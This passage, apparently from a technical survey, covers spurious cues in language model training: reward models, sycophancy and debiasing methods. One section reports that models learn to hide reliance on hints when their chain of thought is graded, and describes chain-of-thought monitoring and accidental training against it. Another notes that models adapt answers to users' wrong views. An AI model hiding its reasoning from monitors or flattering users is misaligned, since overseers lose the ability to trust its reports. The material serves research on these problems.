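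The calculation also assumes that the written steps lead to the answer. If the model reaches an answer first and then writes a solution to fit it, the quality of the solution doesn't affect whether the answer is right. In that case $a=b$, and the reward neither improves nor worsens the written reasoning. This is close to the opposing claim in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), where "causally important" reasoning means reasoning that affects the answer.

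The two positions are compatible, since outcome rewards can improve reasoning on average without guaranteeing sound reasoning in a particular model. How much the rewards help depends on how often wrong reasoning leads to right answers on the training problems. Researchers can estimate this by checking the steps in a sample of solutions with correct answers.

### Shortcut-Aware Reasoning Training

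A third option is to train on complete solutions but give the reasoning more influence than the answer. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Shortcut-Aware Reasoning Training. The method examines two properties of each training example's gradient to look for examples that teach the model to rely on superficial cues.

One is how well the gradient $g_s$ of an example $s$ agrees with the gradient $g_V$ on a held-out set where the cue doesn't determine the answer. They measure this with the cosine of the angle between the two,

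$$A(s)=\frac{g_s\cdot g_V}{\lVert g_s\rVert\,\lVert g_V\rVert}.$$

The other, $R(s)$, is the share of the gradient that comes from the words of the final answer and not from the reasoning before it. To compute it, they add up the sizes of the gradients for the answer words and divide by the total for all words of the solution. A high value suggests that the model is mainly learning what to answer. The two combine into a score and a weight,

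$$S(s)=\max(0,\,0.3-A(s))+\max(0,\,R(s)-0.5),\qquad w(s)=e^{-3S(s)},$$

with the settings used in the main experiment. An example with $A=0.05$ and $R=0.7$ has a score of 0.45 and a weight of 0.26. An example above the first threshold and below the second keeps its full weight.

The researchers argue that a smaller weight still leaves the gradient pointing in a bad direction, so they also change the direction, which they call *gradient surgery*:

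1. If $A(s)$ is below 0.3, they subtract the part of the example's gradient that lies along $g_V$,
$$g_s'=g_s-\gamma\,\frac{g_s\cdot g_V}{\lVert g_V\rVert^2}\,g_V,$$
with $\gamma=1$, which removes that part completely.
2. If $R(s)$ is above 0.5, they halve the part of the gradient that comes from the answer words.

They tested the method on three artificial tasks, each with 2,000 training examples. In one, the model has to determine whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the cue is whether the first number is at least 5. In the other two, it uses a few given numbers to determine whether a company complies with regulations and whether one variable causes another. The training data follow the cue in 70% of examples and the true rule in 30%. The table gives averages over the three tasks.

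| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy where the cue misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| Removing examples the model is confident about | 74.7% | 54.6% |
| Removing examples estimated to be harmful | 76.0% | 47.7% |
| New weights only | 75.2% | 40.1% |
| Gradient surgery only | 73.5% | 40.5% |
| Both | 92.5% | 87.9% |

On examples where the cue misleads, Cao and colleagues report a 40-point lead over the best alternative, by which they mean the method with the best ordinary accuracy. The lead over the method that does best on these examples is 33 points. That is still very large, but there are reasons to be cautious.

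The surgery formula doesn't do what the researchers describe. Suppose a model has one weight for the intended feature and one for the cue, and the held-out gradient is $(-0.5, 0)$. A training example with the gradient $(-0.2,-0.8)$ has an alignment of 0.24, below the threshold, so the method subtracts the part along the held-out gradient and leaves $(0,-0.8)$. This removes the only part that helped with the intended feature and keeps the part for the cue. The subtraction helps only when the alignment is negative, as with $(0.2,-0.8)$, where the first component would have made the model worse.

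Most examples probably fall below the threshold of 0.3 and have their gradients changed, because the average alignment under the full method was −0.03, and even examples that don't teach the cue had alignments around zero. With $\gamma=1$, the changed gradients are at right angles to the held-out gradient, so a small step along them shouldn't improve held-out performance. Either the code differs from the formula or the gain comes from another part of the method.

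The experiments also differ from the problem they are meant to represent, in which, according to the researchers, examples that teach a cue usually have correct labels. Their description suggests that 70% of the training labels in the experiments follow the cue, which would make those labels wrong wherever the cue contradicts the rule. The method also needs 500 held-out examples that all follow the true rule, and none of the 11 alternatives trains on those examples directly.

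The model had only 3.2 million parameters, and every task had a yes-or-no answer that depended on a few numbers. On the addition task, "reasoning consistency" equaled ordinary accuracy for every method listed, so it doesn't show how the model reached its answers. The best settings in the tuning search scored 74.2% where the cue misleads, but the same settings scored 87.9% in the main results. Training took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. A test on a pretrained language model with written solutions would show whether the approach is useful.

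### When the written reasoning is not the reasoning used

Step scores and the extra weight that Cao and colleagues give to reasoning words improve a model's reasoning only if the model uses what it writes. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with hints about the answer and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it.

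Reasoning models usually write a long *chain of thought* before the answer the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two for 12 open-weight models in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint influenced the answer.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the chain of thought | 55.4% |
| In both texts | 32.3% |
| Only in the visible answer | 0.5% |
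| In neither | 11.8% |

A reader of the visible answers alone would miss the hint in about two thirds of these cases, compared with about one eighth for someone who also read the chains of thought. The second figure is encouraging, but a hint is an explicit statement that a model can easily mention. A slight preference for choices that contain "a", as in COPA, may influence an answer without appearing anywhere in the text.

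This objection applies differently to the three kinds of supervision. Ross and colleagues penalize the model's measured sensitivity to its input, so their method doesn't rely on anything the model writes. Ludan and colleagues say they don't claim that the explanations are faithful. Their evidence is that the models made fewer errors and followed the cue less often, which would count even if the explanations were inaccurate. The objection is stronger against process supervision, because its direct result is steps that look better.

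Rewarding reasoning that looks good can hide a model's reliance on superficial cues. Suppose a grader lowers the score whenever the chain of thought mentions a hint. The model can avoid the penalty by ignoring the hint or by not mentioning it. If the hint makes right answers more likely, the model scores higher by using it without mentioning it. Its answers then depend on the hint as much as before, but the chain of thought no longer shows this.

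Developers therefore have a reason to leave the chain of thought out of the reward. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that reading the chain of thought can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only actions and outputs, but that researchers worry changes in training could undermine this. *CoT Monitoring* leaves open whether chains of thought are fully faithful, but notes that a frontier model often wrote down its plans to subvert a task.

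OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but reported in 2026 that it had accidentally graded them for several models. It found no clear decline in people's ability to monitor these models through their chains of thought, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outside reviewer mostly agreed with this analysis in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

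Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. One danger it describes is that a misleading chain of thought leads people to mistake deliberate bad behaviour for an accident. Developers may also use such a model's chains of thought to start training the next model, which could then learn to hide its reasoning too.

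This policy conflicts with process supervision if the scored steps are in the chain of thought. A developer could score only the steps in the visible solution. But the visible text left out the hint in two thirds of the cases above, so good scores there would be weak evidence about how the model reached its answer.

Where the task allows it, a better option is to make the answer depend on the written steps. If the model writes a calculation and a program carries it out, the model can't reach the right number through an arithmetic mistake that cancels an earlier error. In the problem about the absent children, the program would compute 4 × 6 = 24, add 3 as written, and return 27. The outcome score would be 0 without anyone grading the steps. A cue could still influence which calculation the model writes, so this method also needs test problems where the familiar calculation is wrong.

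## Keeping cues out of preference data and reward models

For many requests, such as explaining the benefits of exercise, no program can check the answer. Developers instead collect pairs of answers, have people or another model pick the better one in each pair, and train a *reward model* to predict these choices. They then use its scores to train the language model. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, the reward model can learn length as a cue, and the language model learns to write longer answers even when the extra text doesn't help.

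### How training amplifies a preference for length

A reward model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one score, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer,

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the calculation used earlier for the two choices in a COPA item, and the loss is again $-\log$ of the probability given to the preferred answer.

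Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 65% of pairs. A scorer that uses only length is then right 65% of the time. Its loss is lowest when it scores the longer answer $\ln(0.65/0.35)=0.62$ higher than the shorter one.

The next stage trains the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the second term penalises moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the original model writes a long answer half of the time. With $\beta=1$, the trained model would write one 65% of the time, the same share as in the preference data. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the odds of a long answer grow by a factor of $e^{6.2}$, or about 490, and the trained model writes one 99.8% of the time.

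Selecting answers has a similar effect without any training. In *best-of-N* sampling, the language model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. With eight answers, at least one is long in 99.6% of cases, so a reward model that scores only by length almost always picks a long one. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model without a separate reward model, using $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ as the score. The language model is therefore trained directly on any cue in the pairs.

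Some of the preference for length is justified. Suppose that in half of the pairs the extra text is useful and people prefer the longer answer 80% of the time, while in the other half it is padding and they have no preference. The overall figure is again 65%. A good reward model would score the longer answer 1.39 higher in the first half and the same as the shorter one in the second. ODIN, an earlier method, learns a quality score that is uncorrelated with length. In this example, that would mean subtracting 0.69, the average lead, from every longer answer's score. The reward model would then predict that the longer answer wins 67% of the time when the extra text is useful and 33% when it is padding, instead of the correct 80% and 50%.

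### Comparing reward models with people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for undeserved preferences in reward models by comparing their choices with people's on pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both answers in a pair were rewrites and neither gained from the rewriting itself. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

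The four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, which is slightly worse than chance. They disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs for lists.

Reward models' choices need to be compared with people's, not just with the training data, to tell whether the models amplify a cue. People preferred lists about as often as the reward models did when the two answers differed in little else. Compared only with the training data, the models' preference would look like amplification, because they preferred the list in 89.5% of test pairs, while annotators had chosen it in 65.5% of the training pairs where only one answer had list formatting. Jargon is a clearer case of amplification. Annotators had chosen the answer with jargon in only 54.4% of the training pairs where the other answer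 had none, and the reward models preferred it far more often than people did in the test. Averaged over the five features, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge the pairs. These models preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time. People preferred it about 50% of the time, and the reward models slightly less often than that. Using such judges to label preference pairs could therefore introduce a cue that human labels would not contain.

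As a remedy, the researchers take training pairs in which neither answer has the feature and have GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, which stays rejected. They then fine-tune the reward model on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones. The model's disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. Its average score on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, hardly changed.

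Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the original models preferred lists no more often than people did and flattery somewhat less often. This explanation is likely, because the feature appears only in the losing answers of the new pairs, so training on them teaches the model to treat it as a sign of a bad answer. Edited film reviews similarly turned a word into a cue for the opposite label. Adding the feature to the winning answer in an equal number of pairs would make it uninformative. With 100 test pairs per feature, however, changes of four or five points could also be chance.

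*HARVE* (2026) removes known cues from a reward model without retraining it. A reward model usually computes its score as $r=w\cdot h$, where $h$ is its last internal representation and $w$ is a vector of weights. The method finds several directions in $h$ that separate good answers from answers that exploit a weakness of the reward model. It then applies the projection described earlier to $w$ instead of $h$, so that moving $h$ along these directions no longer changes the score. The researchers report that this made eight reward models more robust, worked better than fine-tuning and preserved general ability. Their benchmark has 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 ways of exploiting a reward model. If useful detail moves $h$ in the same direction as padding, the edit removes credit for both.

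### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Both of these remedies require examples of the cue. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, avoid this by using the fact that padding, formatting and stock phrases look much the same whatever the prompt. For each prompt, they take the preferred and the rejected answer from two other random examples, which gives six answers including the prompt's own two. They label the new pairs by two rules:

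- An answer written for this prompt beats an answer written for another prompt.
- Two answers written for other prompts tie.

This gives eight new pairs with a winner and six ties for every original pair. Among the eight winners, four are answers that people preferred and four are answers that people rejected, and the losers have the same mix. Any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt is therefore equally common on both sides. If the longer answer wins 65% of the original pairs, it wins

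$$\frac{0.65+8\times0.50}{9}=51.7\%$$

of all pairs with a winner. The same calculation works for features that nobody has noticed, as it does for mirrored instances.

Most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept only those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. This expanded their 700,000 original pairs to 2.4 million. In the original data, the preferred answer was longer about 60% of the time. In the expanded data, preferred answers were slightly shorter than rejected ones on average, probably because the filter kept pairs in which the ordinary model had wrongly picked the longer answer.

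The method leaves a gap because a reward model can pick the winner in all eight new pairs that have one by checking which answer is on topic. It could learn to check the topic first and still score the longer answer higher when both are on topic. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that the expanded data remove the influence of prompt-independent features, but the proof doesn't seem to exclude this combined rule. The original labels do at least preserve any justified preference for length.

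Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The table shows the results of using the reward models to select answers from Gemma-2-9b-it or to train it. The win rate is against GPT-4's answers, and the adjusted rate estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

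| Reward model | Use | Characters per answer | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 2,992 | 57.6% | 40.5% |
| With borrowed answers | Best of 64 | 1,770 | 63.0% | 62.8% |
| Ordinary | DPO | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% |
| ODIN | DPO | 1,559 | 37.1% | 48.3% |
| With borrowed answers | DPO | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% |

The adjusted gains are much larger than the plain ones. After DPO, the plain win rate rose by only 2.2 points, but the answers were 29% shorter. ODIN's answers were even shorter, and their win rate was 4 points lower than that of answers from the ordinary reward model. This fits the concern that a score uncorrelated with length also penalises useful text.

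The ties contributed little. Without them, the adjusted win rate after DPO was 51.7%, and the overall score on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, rose slightly from 8.31 to 8.44.

Liu and colleagues also planted a cue by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers. They then added it to a random share of the answers in best-of-N sampling. The reward model trained with borrowed answers picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary one. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found borrowed answers effective. Its own method expands the training data with answers designed to mislead the reward model.

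### Varying what makes an answer good

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the qualities that a reward model should care about, such as factual accuracy and relevance. There are far fewer of these than possible cues, and a language model can list them. The method, Crome, works as follows:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter for a question.
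2. It rewrites an answer to make one quality better or worse and leave the rest alone as far as possible. The better version wins the new pair.
3. The method attaches both original and rewritten pairs to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. It keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and trains on these together with the original data.

If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, winner minus loser where there is a winner, the loss is

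$$L=-\sum_{\text{winner}}\log\sigma(\Delta)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{tie}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

with $\lambda=1$. A tied pair adds 0.69 to the loss when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The paper prints the second term with the opposite sign, which would reward large differences and is presumably a misprint.)

This design handles cases where improving an answer also makes it longer. Suppose that a clearer explanation of exercise is also a longer one. From the first pair, the reward model learns to prefer the longer version. When the same two texts appear under a question about tax forms, neither is useful, so the pair is labeled a tie and the reward model learns not to reward length alone. In the rewritten pairs, both answers are also on topic, so the reward model can't pick the better one just by checking the topic.

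The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B that reads both answers together.

| Training | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| Borrowed answers | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than the average for borrowed answers across three base models and two kinds of reward model. It did worse on difficult chat questions in three of the six combinations of base model and reward model.

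Part of the gain probably comes from what Gemini has learned about good answers. When the open model Gemma-3-27B wrote the new versions instead, the lead over borrowed answers fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the gain comes from the method, but the drop suggests that the quality of the rewriting matters about as much.

reWordBench tests robustness by changing prompts and answers without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome did better than borrowed answers on 21 of 23 kinds of change. However, its accuracy dropped by 19.8% relative to RewardBench, nearly as much as the 21.5% drop for borrowed answers. Most of its lead therefore comes from being more accurate in general, and only a little from being less sensitive to the changes.

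Every version with ties did better than training on the rewritten pairs alone. The best version on reWordBench used another kind of tie, in which a language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one but keeps its style. Both answers are on topic, so training on these ties penalises the combined rule that borrowed answers still allow. The rewriting is imperfect, though, and the tie label is wrong if the rewritten answer is still worse than the preferred one.

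In best-of-N sampling judged by GPT-4, Crome's choices beat those of the reward model with borrowed answers 28.0% to 14.1% when $N$ was 4 and 45.5% to 22.0% when $N$ was 32. The lead widened mainly because there were fewer ties. In both cases, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties.

### Making the answer independent of the user's opinion

Agreement with the user can also become a cue. Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it adapts its answers to the user's view even when that view is wrong. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that PaLM models agreed with users more as they grew to 540 billion parameters and after training to follow instructions. Models even accepted sums they otherwise recognised as false if the user endorsed them. To counter this, the researchers turned public language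 datasets into prompts in which the user's opinion is unrelated to the truth, and fine-tuned models on the correct answers. This balances the cue but requires questions with known answers.

*Consistency training* doesn't need them. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, used the model's own answers in three steps:

1. Ask the model a question in neutral form and record its reasoning and answer.
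2. Add a sentence to the question in which the user suggests an answer chosen at random.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the altered question.

Because the choice is random, the user is sometimes right. If the suggestion were always wrong, the model could learn to reject whatever the user proposes.

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such examples and an equal number of ordinary instructions, and averaged the results of eight training runs. They measured how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt biased it towards that answer. For comparison, they trained a control model on its own answers to neutral questions. The last two rows use a simpler measure, the share of answers that changed when the user asked "Are you sure?" or when the order of two candidate answers was swapped.

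| Cue in the prompt | Original | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| An earlier example has a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black squares mark the correct answers in the examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Order of the candidate answers | 51% | 48% | 49% |

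The average effect across eight cues that did not occur in training, including three not shown here, fell from 43% to 27%. It fell to 38% in the control, so about a third of the improvement came from further training of any kind. Training on many paraphrases of the user's suggestion reduced the effect by 37% in relative terms, compared with 20% for a single wording.

The method hardly reduced the effect of answer order, perhaps because this cue is not a sentence that the model can ignore. It also did little to stop wrong arguments from misleading the model. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model copies an argument's steps into its own reasoning, whereas most of the other cues only draw it towards one choice.

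Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied this method to newer models and compared it with a version that acts on the internal representation. That version penalises the squared distance between the model's representation of the altered prompt and the original model's representation of the neutral one,

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(\text{altered})-h_{\text{init},t,l}(\text{neutral})\big\rVert^2,$$

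averaged over all layers $l$ and over the words $t$ at the end of the prompt that both versions share. Before training anything, the researchers copied the neutral representations directly into Gemma 2 2B while it read the altered prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying. Training with the penalty reached only 64%.

The next table gives the share of MMLU questions on which each model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user. For DPO, the preferred answer is the model's response to the neutral prompt and the rejected answer is its response to the altered prompt. "Older answers" means fine-tuning on responses that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote for the earlier study.

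| Model | Original | Older answers | DPO | Consistent answers | Consistent representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

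The two kinds of consistency training do about equally well, and training on answers is simpler because it needs no access to the model's layers. DPO did best on the smallest model but made Gemini 2.5 Flash considerably more sycophantic. Fine-tuning Gemini on the older answers lowered its ordinary MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, while training on its own answers lowered it only to 89.1%.

The gain for Gemini is modest, even allowing for its good starting point. A model that gets 9.7% of questions wrong would pick any particular wrong choice about 3% of the time without a suggestion. The original Gemini picked the suggested wrong choice 14% of the time, so the suggestion accounted for about 11 points, and consistency training removed 3 of those.

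Neither group tested whether the models still agree with users who are right. All the suggestions in the tests were wrong, so a model that had learned to contradict the user would score very well. This is a particular concern for the newer experiments because the training suggestions may all have been wrong too. Irpan and colleagues describe them as incorrect, but also say they used the earlier dataset, in which suggestions are random. Adding test questions with correct suggestions would show whether the models simply contradict the user.

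Even with random suggestions, consistency training teaches the model to give the user's opinion no weight as evidence. If the model's own answer is wrong and the user's is right, it learns to keep the wrong one. That may be acceptable for exam questions, but not when the user knows something the model doesn't, such as their own symptoms. Irpan and colleagues warn that models might learn to ignore too much of the prompt, and that if the response to the neutral prompt was bad, consistency training can make the bad behaviour consistent.

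### Supervised fine-tuning compared with preference optimization

Developers can also choose whether to train a model on good answers alone or on comparisons between good and bad ones. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested whether this choice affects reliance on cues. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO, a related method that learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. They planted a regularity in either 10% or 90% of the training data. The table gives accuracy at 10% and then at 90%, averaged over the three models.

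| Task and planted regularity | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct solutions contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Mathematics: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions on a text: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions on a text: the answer comes late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
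| Questions on a text: the preferred response is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are relatively robust in mathematics and that supervised fine-tuning is stronger on questions about a text. But these differences already appear at 10%, and the study has no comparison without a planted regularity, so they may have little to do with cues. The changes from 10% to 90% suggest a different conclusion for questions about a text. In the two cases where any method lost much, supervised fine-tuning lost 12 and 36 points, while DPO lost less than 3 points in both.

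This doesn't establish that DPO is more robust, because the researchers trained the model much less with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning, and a model that changes less in training will also learn less of a cue. Supervised fine-tuning made three passes through the data to DPO's one, at a learning rate almost seven times as high.

The planted dates had almost no effect on accuracy. They were in the answers, and a model can add a needless date to every answer and still be correct. Counting the dates in the models' answers would have shown whether they had learned the cue. In the LoRA experiments by Mateos Salles and colleagues, a date in one class of training texts determined nearly every prediction, but that date was in the input, so the model relied on it instead of reading the text.

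## Checking what the model relies on after training

After trying to stop a model from using a cue, researchers usually test it on a challenge set for that cue. A higher score shows that the model follows the cue less often, but not what it does instead. The model might use the intended reasoning, switch to another cue that the challenge set leaves in place, or guess.

Nobody can list all the cues in a real dataset, so it is hard to tell these possibilities apart. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) therefore built six artificial datasets, planted two cues in each, and gave the debiasing methods information about only one of the two.

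### Six tasks with a hidden cue

Every item is a pair of texts with a yes-or-no answer. In the first three tasks, each text is a list of ten numbers.

| Task | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|
| Greater Number | Does the first list start with the larger number? |
| Sum Numbers | Do the first five numbers add up to more in the first list? |
| Factorization | In either list, is the sum of the first five numbers divisible by 7, 11 or 13? |
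| Lexical inference | Are the words that differ between two sentences synonyms (yes) or antonyms (no)? |
| Logical inference | Does a list of people make a statement with "and" and "or" true? |
| Commonsense inference | In "The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders", is "he" the sniper? |

The targeted cue is a single token. In the number tasks, one list contains a 1 if the answer is yes and a 2 if it is no. The hidden cue is an overlap between the lists, whose last numbers match if the answer is yes and whose second-to-last numbers match if it is no. The sentence tasks have similar cues, such as a changed verb and a phrase that either matches or differs between the two sentences. Some items contain neither cue.

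The researchers fine-tuned BERT with the ordinary loss and with three methods described earlier: reweighting (by one minus the cue-only model's confidence), the product of experts, and confidence regularization. They measured how often each model's prediction agreed with the answer a cue pointed to, using test items where the cue is unrelated to the correct answer. Agreement is 0.5 for a model that ignores the cue and 1 for a model that always follows it.

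The table shows the results of ordinary training and then of reweighting, averaged over five random seeds.

| Task | Agreement with targeted cue | Agreement with hidden cue | Accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Number | 0.986 → 0.501 | 0.534 → 0.590 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Sum Numbers | 0.978 → 0.499 | 0.606 → 0.904 | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| Factorization | 0.979 → 0.501 | 0.687 → 0.995 | 49.9% → 49.9% |
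| Lexical inference | 0.902 → 0.486 | 0.750 → 0.999 | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| Logical inference | 0.847 → 0.492 | 0.637 → 0.904 | 100.0% → 99.7% |
| Commonsense inference | 0.924 → 0.474 | 0.727 → 1.000 | 50.2% → 51.1% |

Reweighting almost eliminated reliance on the targeted cue in all six tasks, but it increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six and never clearly improved accuracy on items without cues. Once the loss discounts the targeted cue, using the hidden cue is probably the easiest remaining way to lower the loss, since checking whether two numbers match is simpler than adding up ten. Reliance on the hidden cue increased least in Greater Number, where the intended rule also compares two numbers.

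The product of experts had much the same effect, except that in Sum Numbers agreement with the hidden cue rose only to 0.627. Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing "consistently increases" reliance on the hidden cue, but it did so in only 15 of the 18 combinations of task and method. The three exceptions all used confidence regularization, which keeps every example at full weight. Confidence regularization also left more reliance on the targeted cue in some tasks, with an agreement of 0.683 in commonsense inference. In Greater Number, it lowered accuracy without cues from 94.5% to 85.5%.

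### What a challenge set would have shown

These figures allow an estimate of how the models would have done on a challenge set for the targeted cue. Agreement is an average over items where the cue is right and items where it misleads. To reach 0.924, the ordinary model in commonsense inference must have followed the cue on at least 85% of the misleading items, so it got at most 15% of them right. After reweighting, it would get about half of them right. The model would therefore gain about 35 points or more on a challenge set, even though it still can't work out what a pronoun refers to.

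The gain would look even larger if the challenge set came from the same source as the training data, because the hidden cue would still predict the right answers. If half of the items contained the cue, the reweighted model would get all of those right and about 51% of the others, or roughly 76% overall.

A rise in accuracy from far below chance to about chance is weak evidence of better reasoning. A model that stopped following word overlap and merely guessed would score about 50% on the half of HANS where overlap misleads. Sanh and colleagues got 56.4% on that half from BERT with a product of experts, which is not much higher. Their model wasn't merely guessing, though, because it scored 81.1% on the other half, where guessing would also give about 50%.

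A test without any cues isn't sufficient either, because a model can be capable of the intended reasoning and still not use it when a cue is available. In logical inference, the reweighted model got 99.7% right when neither cue was present, so it had learned the task. But its agreement with the hidden cue was 0.904, which means it got at most 19% right when that cue was misleading.

### When there is no other cue to switch to

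Ravichander and colleagues also trained models on versions of the six datasets that contained only the targeted cue. In Greater Number, reweighting now raised accuracy without cues from 86.7% to 95.5%, and the product of experts did almost as well. In the other five tasks, no method raised this accuracy by more than 2.5 points, and some lowered it by much more. The product of experts lowered it by 15 points in Sum Numbers, and reweighting lowered it by 10 in logical inference.

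Accuracy in Factorization and commonsense inference stayed near 50% with every method. The researchers conclude that debiasing can help if the model can learn the task but takes a shortcut instead. If the task is beyond the model, removing the shortcut leaves it with nothing to use.

The training data also affect which cue a model relies on. In another experiment on lexical inference, the researchers gave some training examples wrong labels. As the share of wrong labels grew, models trained with the ordinary loss or confidence regularization relied more on the targeted cue. Reweighting, the product of experts and deleting the examples with the targeted cue made models rely more on the hidden cue, and deletion had the strongest effect. Reweighting and the product of experts suppressed the targeted cue better as the dataset grew.

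These results all come from small artificial datasets, and the paper gives averages over the five seeds without their spread. The researchers repeated the sentence tasks with DeBERTa-large, a stronger model than BERT, and report that their conclusions hold. However, the figure with the DeBERTa results is captioned as showing the hidden cue, while its labels refer to the targeted one.

Real data contain cues that researchers overlook. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that current language models rely on a link between a sentence's grammatical structure and its subject area, and that people can use this link to get past a model's refusals. Its evidence for GPT-4o and Llama 4 is tentative because the researchers couldn't confirm that these models had trained on the dataset in question. They also didn't test reasoning models.

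### Whether the cue is still readable inside the model

Another way to check a model is to look for the cue in its internal representation. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) did this for BERT models trained with the ordinary loss and with several debiasing methods, in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. They froze each model and trained a linear probe on its representations to predict whether the cue is present, for example whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. Belinkov and colleagues' classifiers predicted the NLI label instead.

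They measured how easily a probe can find the cue by its *compression*,

$$C=\frac{L_{\text{uniform}}}{L_{\text{online}}},$$

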